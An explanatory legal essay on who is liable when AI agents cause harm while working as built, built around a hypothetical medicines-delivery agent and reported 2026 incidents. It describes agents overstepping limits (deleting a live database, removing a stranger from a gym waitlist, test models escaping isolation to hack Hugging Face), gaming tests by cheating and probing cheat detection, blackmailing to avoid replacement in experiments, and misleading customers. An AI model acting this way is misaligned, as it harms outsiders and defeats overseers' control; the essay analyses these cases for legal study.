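# Legal responsibility for harm done by AI agents that worked as built

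## Harm without malfunction and the basic rules of liability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems, with little human review of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, order stock and plan deliveries. When an agent injures someone or costs them money, the victim's claim usually falls under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. In the United States, judges have developed tort law mostly case by case and state by state.

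Some claims over harm done by AI agents are fairly simple because something broke, such as a bug in the code or a dead sensor. Harm without malfunction is harder to deal with because the code, hardware and model all meet their written specifications and the agent still does damage. The victim's lawyer has no broken part to point to, and each company involved can truthfully say that its own component worked as documented.

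Three existing bodies of law offer ways to assign blame. *Respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer") makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of employment, meaning in the course of their work. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, which some courts accept, a company is treated as knowing everything its employees separately know, even if no single employee knew enough to see the problem. Products liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. It distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is dangerous and so every copy is too. Lawyers developed these rules for cases involving delivery drivers, banks and exploding soda bottles, and they disagree about how far the rules apply to software.

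### What an agent is and who stands behind it

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Software around the model gives it instructions, a memory and tools that let it do things such as send an email or change a record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 widely used agents and sets four conditions for including a product. The product must make consequential decisions without continuous input from a user, and it must break a high-level goal into steps, which in practice meant at least three tool calls on its own. It must also be able to change things outside the conversation and cope with instructions that leave a lot out.

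That tolerance for incomplete instructions makes agents useful, but it also creates much of the legal trouble. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any profitable method. A human employee would assume many limits that the boss never mentioned. The user can't list them all, because anticipating every scenario would be impossibly costly, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out.

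Several companies usually help build and run an agent. The developer trains and supplies the model. An integrator connects the model to tools and sells the result as a platform or a finished product. The deployer uses the agent in its business and sets its goal and permissions. The user interacts with the agent day to day, and may be the deployer's employee or customer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists much the same roles and adds tool suppliers. One company can fill more than one role. OpenAI, for example, both trains the model and builds the product for ChatGPT Agent. Most other firms use another company's model, and nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

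The split matters because it also divides what each party knows. Businesses can configure their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform, and Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a "joint product" of the platform and the business customer. Neither fully controls or can see what the other put in. The platform cannot foresee every use, while the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

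Several parties can therefore be responsible for the same harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a case in which a user asks an agent to arrange speaking access or meetings around Davos and a five-figure financial commitment results. It argues that such a general request should not count as permission to spend the money. The developer, the tool provider or the deployer may be liable for leaving out spending caps or a confirmation step, and a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay may share responsibility.

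### Behaviour that nobody wrote

When ordinary software causes harm, someone can usually find the line of code responsible. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares such software to a vending machine, which dispenses a drink at the press of a button because a designer fixed that response in advance. The makers of a machine-learning spam filter instead give it examples of spam and ordinary mail, from which it develops its own rules for sorting new messages.

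Language models take this much further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as a network of simple connected units, and training as adjusting the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text and other data. They then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The model's dispositions result from the developer's choice of data and rewards, but nobody writes them directly.

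OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but unusually clear example of the mechanism, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward meant to encourage playful language also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

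Training can also produce behavior that looks correct until conditions change. Researchers on OpenAI's alignment blog describe a game-playing system that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the system learned to run to the right. During training, nobody could have told from the score that it had not learned to seek the coin.

Someone can be at fault for behaviour that no one wrote or intended, and a court will care a good deal about whether anyone could have caught it. OpenAI, for example, found the goblin reward and removed it, though GPT-5.5 had started training by then and picked up the habit too.

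### The medicines-delivery example

Suppose a company delivers medicines to people's homes. It licenses a model from a developer and sets up an agent to run its dispatch and customer messages. The company gives the agent one goal, which is to make the cost per delivery as low as possible while delivering at least 95% of orders on time.

The agent does well on both counts. Part of the saving comes from refunds. Customers whose orders arrive late can claim $150, and the agent tells them that refunds "cannot be guaranteed". This is true, because the company checks each claim before paying, but it misleads customers who are owed the money into thinking there is little point in asking. As a result, 4,000 of them give up, losing $600,000 in total. If those were all the late orders, and the company only just met its 95% on-time target, it shipped 80,000 orders and the unpaid refunds cut the cost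 of each by $7.50, which is a large enough saving that an optimiser looking to cut costs will find it.

The other part comes from the agent's use of uncooled vans to deliver insulin. These vans are cheaper to run, and the agent's constraints did not include temperature. Insulin spoils in heat, and a patient who relies on a spoiled batch ends up in hospital, with losses of $300,000.

No component failed in either case. The model produced fluent and accurate sentences, the routing software routed, and the vans ran on time.

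### Three meanings of "worked correctly"

The delivery company's engineers could say that the agent worked correctly, and the patient would find that absurd, because they would mean different things by "worked correctly."

One meaning is that the agent met its written specification. Here it plainly did: costs fell and 95% of orders were on time.

Another is that the agent did what its maker or user intended. Nobody at the company wanted to ship warm insulin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to define the gap between what was specified and what was intended. Let G_S(π) be the expected score of a behaviour π on the specified criterion, and G_H(π) its expected score on the objective people actually had. A difference between the two proves very little, because every written criterion leaves something out. The specification is defective in a way that matters if optimising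 G_S can select behaviour that violates what people required. The insulin specification is clearly defective in this sense, because a plan with cooled vans costs more and is no more punctual, so it scores lower than the plan that hurts someone. The refund messages are a less clear case. A manager who asked for lower costs might have been appalled by them or quietly pleased, and intention is hard to prove either way.

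The remaining meaning is that the agent was as safe as people are entitled to expect. This standard does not depend on what anyone at the company intended. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on engineering terminology, describes safety as avoiding intolerable harm to people, property, the environment or the mission, under intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also cites the international standard ISO 21448, which covers unreasonable risk from the shortcomings of a function even when no system fails. So engineers already have a category for the uncooled van. The lost refunds fit that category less well, although a customer is surely entitled to expect an honest answer about money.

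Safety engineers have long argued that accidents can happen even when every component of a system is perfectly reliable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites Nancy Leveson, who works on the safety of complex systems, for the claim that safety is a property of the whole system, whereas reliability is a property of its components. A well-designed system can also prevent an unreliable component from causing harm. For example, a lock on the loading bay that kept insulin out of uncooled vans would have protected the patient whatever the agent planned. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that accidents in which no component fails may have no single root cause, which would make it harder to name a defendant.

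Harm without malfunction covers agents that meet their specification but still do what nobody intended, or are less safe than people may legitimately expect. Alignment aims to close that gap by making an AI system pursue what people intend and may legitimately expect, beyond the literal goal they gave it. One could argue that a specification that omits temperature is simply broken, so this category does not really exist. Even if so, somebody still has to decide whether the fault lies with the deployer who forgot to mention temperature or with the developer whose model did not flag the omission.

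### The basic rules of liability

Negligence is the default rule. A defendant is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care that it owed to the victim, and the victim has to prove the duty, the breach, the injury and the causal link. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, cites the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, under which leaving out a precaution is careless only if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For the insulin, the test compares the extra price of cooled vans with the cost of a patient's illness multiplied by the chance of it happening. The patient probably has a good case against the delivery company. The case against the developer is harder because the developer may not have known about the vans.

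Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. Products liability is the standard example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the plaintiff generally must prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused an injury. As Herbosch notes, harmful AI outputs usually count as design defects, which courts commonly judge by weighing risk against utility, and this reintroduces much of the argument about reasonable care.

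Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong committed by another, and *respondeat superior* is the form that applies to employers. An employer can be liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. Gabison and Xian contrast this with negligent hiring and negligent supervision, where a company is liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising whoever did the harm. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer other than the defendant, so it is difficult to apply if the law treats an AI agent as a tool.

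The last term, pure economic loss, means loss of money that does not follow from injury to the victim's person or property. Courts often refuse to award damages for it in negligence, especially where the two sides had a contract that could have covered the loss. How often they refuse varies by state. Farnsworth, in *The Economic Loss Rule*, calls this rule the most important recent development in American tort law and the most confusing.

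### Why the two harms need separate treatment

The patient's $300,000 loss is also financial, but it results from a bodily injury, so the economic loss rule does not apply. The patient can sue for negligence and, in principle, under products liability, which the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes as liability for injury to a person or to property. The parties will dispute whether an agent is a product and, if it is, whether a missing temperature limit makes it defective.

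The 4,000 customers together lost twice as much, but their legal position is different because they suffered no physical injury or property damage. Products liability is of little use to them, and the economic loss rule is an obstacle to an ordinary negligence claim. They may have a contract claim for the refunds, but they may never learn that they were owed them, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $150.

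A fraud claim is more promising. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats fraud separately from the unintentional infliction of economic loss. Courts have also distinguished the two. The ALI Adviser, the institute's news site, reports that in *Dhital v. Nissan North America* (2022) a California appeal court held that the economic loss rule did not bar claims for fraudulent inducement.

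Fraud, however, generally requires that the defendant knew the statement would mislead or did not care whether it did. One employee at the delivery company may have known how the agent worded its messages, and another may have known that customers who insisted got their money. If neither knew both facts, the customers need a way to combine the two employees' knowledge, and the collective knowledge doctrine is the most obvious one. The doctrine is much less useful to the patient, who can sue for carelessness without proving what anyone knew.

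Of the three doctrines, only *respondeat superior* could plausibly cover both harms. If a human clerk had misled the customers and a human dispatcher had loaded the insulin, each acting carelessly or worse in the course of their jobs, the company would be liable for both harms, subject to the usual limits on claims for lost money.

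## Recorded cases and experiments

The medicines company is fictional, but AI agents caused similar trouble several times in 2026. In two of the main cases, at PocketOS and an Australian gym, people were using deployed agents for their own purposes. In the others, a developer was testing a model and the harm reached people outside the test. A developer chooses most of a test's conditions, including which safeguards to leave off, so it will find it harder to blame anyone else for the harm.

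### PocketOS and the fitness class

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database that customers of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, rely on, along with the backups. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, months of data disappeared and the outage lasted 30 hours. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that at least some of the data was recovered after the chief executive of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, stepped in to help.

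Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he pointed out that Railway's interface erased live data and backups on a single command without asking for confirmation. The agent also had access rights broad enough for an error in a test environment to affect the live one. Railway was promoting coding agents to its customers at the time, so it would have difficulty arguing that this use was unforeseeable.

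On Crane's account, Railway's interface worked as designed. The agent, however, was given work in the test environment and destroyed the live database, so it did not follow its instructions, do what its user intended or meet any reasonable standard of safety. The case therefore illustrates Leveson's point about unsafe systems better than it illustrates an agent reaching its goal in a harmful way. PocketOS, which had chosen to use the agent, bore much of the loss itself. The outsiders were the rental businesses, and because they mainly lost money, the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to their claims.

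The Australian fitness-class booking did far less damage but is a better example of harm done by an agent that worked as built. The Australian broadcaster ABC News reported on August 10 that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to get him into a popular class. The assistant ran on Claude through an agent platform called OpenClaw. It found and used a flaw in the gym's booking system to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). When Andrew asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list. Andrew told it to reverse the change, but it could not, and he then reported the flaw to the gym, according to the identity-verification company Sumsub (2026).

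The assistant did what the request literally said, but Andrew plainly had not intended the method, and the stranger was entitled to expect that somebody else's software would leave their place alone. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, cited the episode as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* emphasized that the gym's software never checked whose booking a user was canceling. The stranger lost one place on a list, which was too small a loss for a lawsuit. If the loss had been larger, the stranger would still have had no employer to sue, because Andrew was using the agent for himself.

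### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to exploit weaknesses in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had reduced safeguards and worked inside an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out, and between July 10 and 13 they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller share.

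Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. In late May, one OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that investigated at OpenAI's request, counted 1,200 agents on the board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

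Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already obtained answers by cheating. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test detected cheating, so they could evade detection. But the agents were relying on a published version of the scoring program, and OpenAI had been using a different version that did not check for cheating, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

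The agents had therefore met the specification, in the sense that the scoring program would have accepted their work, before they did most of the damage. OpenAI did not intend this behavior and calls it misaligned, and Hugging Face could certainly expect another company's test to stay within that company's own systems. The case is still not a pure example of harm without malfunction, because the test's isolation failed, partly through flaws in third-party software that OpenAI had not known about.

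People disagree about how much of this to attribute to the models. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said that the system "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in the same report that switching off safeguards is a human decision.

 

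OpenAI's follow-up tests lend Cools some support. In the same test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These findings would be very strong evidence for a lawyer arguing carelessness. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that outsiders can check only part of this evidence, because METR and Redwood had six days on site and a brief that covered only the attack itself.

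OpenAI answered for the intrusion mostly through public statements and delayed research. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' execution records and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses rather than suing, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* presents as a sign of possible scrutiny under existing law.

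### The false homicide tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a website that collects tips about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. It wrote that it might have information about a case, though it had none. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

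This is the closest real case to the warm insulin example. Someone wrote a sensible list of constraints but left out the one that mattered. The model arguably obeyed the whole list, but Anthropic did not want a false tip, and the police were entitled to accurate information. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but a detective reading the tip could not have known it.

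The site marked the tip as spam, no detective read it, and the harm was slight. The police were angrier about Anthropic's delay in reporting it. Anthropic found the submission on September 28 but did not tell them until October 7, two days before it published its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the department calling the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the testing process and cut off internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

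### Misconfiguration or misalignment

Anthropic had more serious incidents of its own and changed its view of their cause. In four cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and deleted records there.

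On July 30 Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that reading. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 episode from various points with edited evidence and found that stronger hints that the environment was real changed the model's behavior little, and that only unambiguous evidence stopped it. The company now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stays closer to the July account, in which the environment accidentally misled the model.

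The two readings can both be true, because an injury can have two causes. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Liability is easier to base on the configuration error, which is a familiar kind of fault, like leaving a gate open. The police tip involved no such error, because Anthropic meant that model to use live web pages.

### Measured rates

Recorded incidents can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counts the uneventful runs. Anthropic came closest when it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as those four. But fewer than 2% of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, so most of the runs probably had no opportunity to do this kind of harm. Controlled studies have the opposite problem, because researchers deliberately create the opportunity.

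The study nearest to the medicines example is *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), by Li, Fung and colleagues. Its 40 scenarios each give an agent a multi-step job and a performance target. One version of each scenario tells the agent to produce the outcome, and the other only applies pressure through the target, which helps to separate obedience from misconduct that the agent arrives at by itself. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. More capable models were not necessarily safer, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the strongest in the study, had the highest rate. Models often recognized the conduct as unethical when the researchers asked about it separately. Anthropic saw something similar in a business simulation, where Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing after describing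 it as unethical.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines the people who give the instructions, in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were honest. When they could instead set the machine a goal between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were. Language models also carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did, and guardrails usually reduced this without eliminating it.

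The result is directly relevant to the refund messages. A manager who asks for the lowest cost per delivery never has to tell anyone to discourage claims, and may be more comfortable with the outcome as a result. Rolling dice for small stakes is very different from running a company, but an effect in the same direction is plausible.

The benchmark by Li and colleagues is more relevant to the developer's liability. Results varied widely between models, which suggests that developers could avoid much of this behavior with current methods. That would help a plaintiff who has to show that a safer option existed.

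### From simulations to deployed agents

Researchers choose scenarios that tempt the model, and some are far from ordinary business, so these percentages don't estimate how often a deployed agent will misbehave. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79% of runs. A harsher version let the model leave the executive to die, a setup Anthropic called "extremely contrived" (Fortune, 2025). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) also questions such scenarios because the companies building them have incentives of their own.

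Simulations are much better than recorded cases at showing what changes an agent's behavior, because researchers can alter one thing and rerun the scenario. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer that has measured a 30% rate in its own tests will have trouble arguing in court that the behavior was unforeseeable.

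Even the 30% is hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better with real victims, or they might also conclude that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, because the company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police even though, according to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's tests and score perfectly on its evaluations for that kind of misconduct.

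## Respondeat superior and whether it reaches software

Suppose a human dispatcher employed by the delivery company had sent the insulin in an uncooled van because it was cheaper. The patient could sue the dispatcher, but few dispatchers could pay $300,000. *Respondeat superior* lets the patient collect the whole sum from the company without showing that the company itself did anything wrong. American courts do not apply the rule directly when software makes the same choice. Whether they should depends a good deal on what the rule is for.

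### The rule for a human employee

The usual starting point is section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on people who act for others. The patient has to show that the dispatcher was an employee who committed a tort within the scope of her employment. The company is then liable even if it hired her carefully, trained her well and gave her a written rule about cold storage.

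Under respondeat superior, a worker is an employee if the company controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of her work. Even an unpaid volunteer can be an employee. A company that can tell its dispatcher which van to use easily meets this test.

Respondeat superior requires that the dispatcher herself committed a tort. If a reasonable dispatcher would not have known that heat ruins insulin, she was not negligent, and the company is not liable under the doctrine. This requirement is the hardest one to apply to software, because nobody has settled what would count as carelessness by a program.

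Scope of employment covers work that the employer assigned and any course of conduct under the employer's control. An act falls outside that scope when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. This test favors victims because a dispatcher who mainly wants a bonus but also wants to cut the company's costs is still within scope. Diamantis (2021) points out in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that an employee who disobeys orders is also within scope. He cites a 1972 appeal decision against Hilton Hotels, whose purchasing agent had joined a boycott of suppliers after his managers told him not to. That was a criminal antitrust case, but the courts had borrowed the rule from tort law.

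Lawyers call the two sides of the boundary "detour" and "frolic". A delivery driver who leaves his route to buy a coffee is on a detour, and his employer pays if he hits someone on the way. If he drives the van to another city to see a friend, he is on a frolic, and the victim can sue only him. "Frolic" goes back to Baron Parke, an English judge who in 1834 distinguished a servant on his master's business from one "on a frolic of his own".

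An employer is also generally not liable if the wrongdoer was an independent contractor, meaning someone hired to produce a result who decides how to do the work. For example, a company that hands its parcels to an outside courier firm is usually not liable for the courier's bad driving. The exceptions include unusually dangerous work and some duties that a company may not delegate, and a company can always be liable for its own carelessness in choosing the contractor.

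### The reasons for making employers pay

A company can be liable for an employee's carelessness even if the company itself was careful. One common justification is that the company can train, monitor and discipline its staff, so it can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than the victim can. Another is that the company keeps the profit from the work and should therefore bear the losses that come with it.

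The third reason is that a company can spread the loss. Employees are often judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages a court would award. The delivery company could cover the patient's $300,000 by adding $3.75 to the price of each of its 80,000 orders. With insurance, the cost to each customer would be far smaller.

Judges have not always found these reasons convincing. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returning from shore leave turned the valves on a floating dry dock and flooded it, damaging the dock and his own Coast Guard ship. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard. Judge Henry Friendly doubted that liability would lead the government to prevent such accidents, but he still held it liable. He reasoned that an enterprise should answer for accidents characteristic of its activities, and that sailors who go on leave sometimes come back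 drunk.

The Restatement kept the test of the employee's purpose, though some courts follow *Bushey*. The choice of test matters little for most human employees, but it could matter a great deal for software, which may have no purposes in the relevant sense even though it fails in characteristic ways.

Diamantis thinks the rule is, if anything, too narrow, though critics complain that it is too broad and drives companies to spend too much on compliance. Companies now deal with the outside world through algorithms as well as employees, and he argues that the justifications based on control and benefit apply to both.

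### Why a program is not an employee

The obstacle to applying respondeat superior to software is the definition of agency. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains, agency in the Restatement's sense is a relationship in which one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control. An employee is one kind of agent, and a program is not a person. A comment in the Restatement states expressly that a computer program can be neither a principal (the person on whose behalf an agent acts) nor an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other tool, even if neither designer nor user anticipated it.

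The comment dates from 2006 and describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", so a court could decide that the description no longer holds. A Restatement is also only persuasive authority, so judges can depart from it. But recognizing programs as persons would be a much larger step than extending one rule of liability, and it would do little for victims, because a program has no money to pay them.

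The user of an agent can be liable even if the agent is considered a tool. A company can be negligent in how it uses a tool, and what it tells customers through a tool is its own statement. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow discounts after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

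Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

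In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada itself had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not use vicarious liability, although the case is often cited as one in which a company had to answer for its AI as it would for an employee. The decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada. The chatbot's answer was also wrong, whereas the refund messages in the medicines example are true but misleading, which makes them a harder case. The decision still helps those customers, because the company could hardly disown the messages as the agent's words.

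The tool rule and *respondeat superior* give different results when the company was careful. In the example as it stands, the patient may not need vicarious liability, because the company was probably negligent in leaving temperature out of the agent's constraints. Suppose instead that the company had included a temperature limit and tested the agent thoroughly, but the agent met the limit by averaging the readings over a whole day, including the cool night. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen that, a negligence claim against the company fails. The company would have to pay under *respondeat superior* if a human dispatcher had done the same thing.

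A death at a Michigan car-parts plant shows what victims face without vicarious liability. In 2015 an assembly robot bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area it should not have been in and killed Wanda Holbrook, an employee. Her husband sued five robotics companies. According to Diamantis, the husband could not simply argue that one of them had killed her, and had to find some earlier careless act that led indirectly to her death. More than three years after the suit began, one defendant had won judgment before trial and the family was still waiting for an outcome.

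### Employed algorithms

Courts could leave the definition alone and reason by analogy. Anat Lior, a legal scholar, proposed in 2019 that courts treat an AI system as if it were an agent and the people behind it as its principals, without making the system a legal person. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes the appeal of making a provider liable for harms that nobody could foresee, but only when the AI system was acting within its scope. A company, similarly, is not liable for everything its staff do.

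The analogy still needs a test for which systems count as employees and who is responsible for them. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it.

Both conditions, control and benefit, are necessary because either alone would cover too many companies. A cloud provider that can switch off a server has some control over every program running on it, and a shop that rents space in a mall may benefit from the mall's advertising software without controlling it. Neither looks much like an employer. The delivery company clearly does, because it sets the agent's goal and permissions, can change them or switch the agent off, and keeps the savings.

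The best argument for this approach is that it treats like cases alike. The patient suffers the same injury whether a person or a program picked the van, yet under present law a company that replaces its dispatchers with software is no longer vicariously liable for dispatching mistakes. Diamantis believes that some companies are automating partly to avoid this liability. Liability costs are probably a small part of most decisions to automate, but the law should not reward the switch at all.

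He also thinks that judges could make this change without legislation, since judges created *respondeat superior* and later extended it to companies. This remains a proposal. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis set out criteria any such scheme should satisfy, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and concluded that most of the available models fail them.

Desai and Riedl object to the analogy. They argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, so it makes little sense to manage them with incentives and penalties designed for people. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and have engineers prevent those harms through training and the interfaces that limit what an agent can do. This may well be better engineering advice, but it does not help a patient whose insulin has already spoiled. Companies also have more reason to follow the advice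 if they have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

A human agent owes the principal duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fulfill any of them. For example, an AI agent cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from text that a stranger has planted in a document. It may also report that it has deleted information it still holds. In one set of tests they cite, an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

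These are good reasons not to trust an AI agent as one trusts a lawyer or a broker, but weaker reasons to reject vicarious liability. An agent owes the duties to the principal, so an injured stranger does not have to show that the employee was loyal or competent. Employers pay most often for employees who were neither. If anything, a company that puts an unreliable worker in charge of medicines has a weak case for escaping liability for the harm that results.

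Their point about deterrence is stronger. A human dispatcher has a job, savings and a reputation to lose, so she has reasons to be careful even if her employer is not. An AI agent has none of these, and suing it would achieve nothing, so any deterrent has to act on the companies that build and run it. That supports making companies pay, but it also means that the legal rule has to prevent harm that employees' own caution now helps prevent.

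### Leaving the job

*Acting with AI* uses the rules on frolics and contractors to sort cases by what the agent did at each stage. It proposes that courts use the agent's logs to answer four questions. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions? Did the agent fail to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect outsiders?

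If the harmful step was a means to the user's goal, the paper compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. In the Davos case, the user chose the result but not the method, so he should not automatically be liable for the payment his agent agreed to. If the step did not serve the user's goal, the agent has substituted a goal of its own. The paper calls this autonomous drift and treats it as a frolic, which ends the user's responsibility and makes the developer strictly liable for a design defect. Its example is a companion chatbot that, without instruction, gradually moves a long conversation toward encouraging self-harm.

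Under this scheme, the insulin delivery is not a frolic. The agent had permission to assign vans, and it chose uncooled ones to cut the cost per delivery, as the company had asked. The refund messages served the same goal. A court applying section 7.07 to a human dispatcher and a human clerk would reach the same result without much difficulty, even if a manager had told the clerk to be frank about refunds.

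Most harm that an AI agent does without malfunctioning will probably fall within the scope of employment, because an agent that reaches its target by a harmful shortcut is still doing its job, like a driver who speeds to finish his round.

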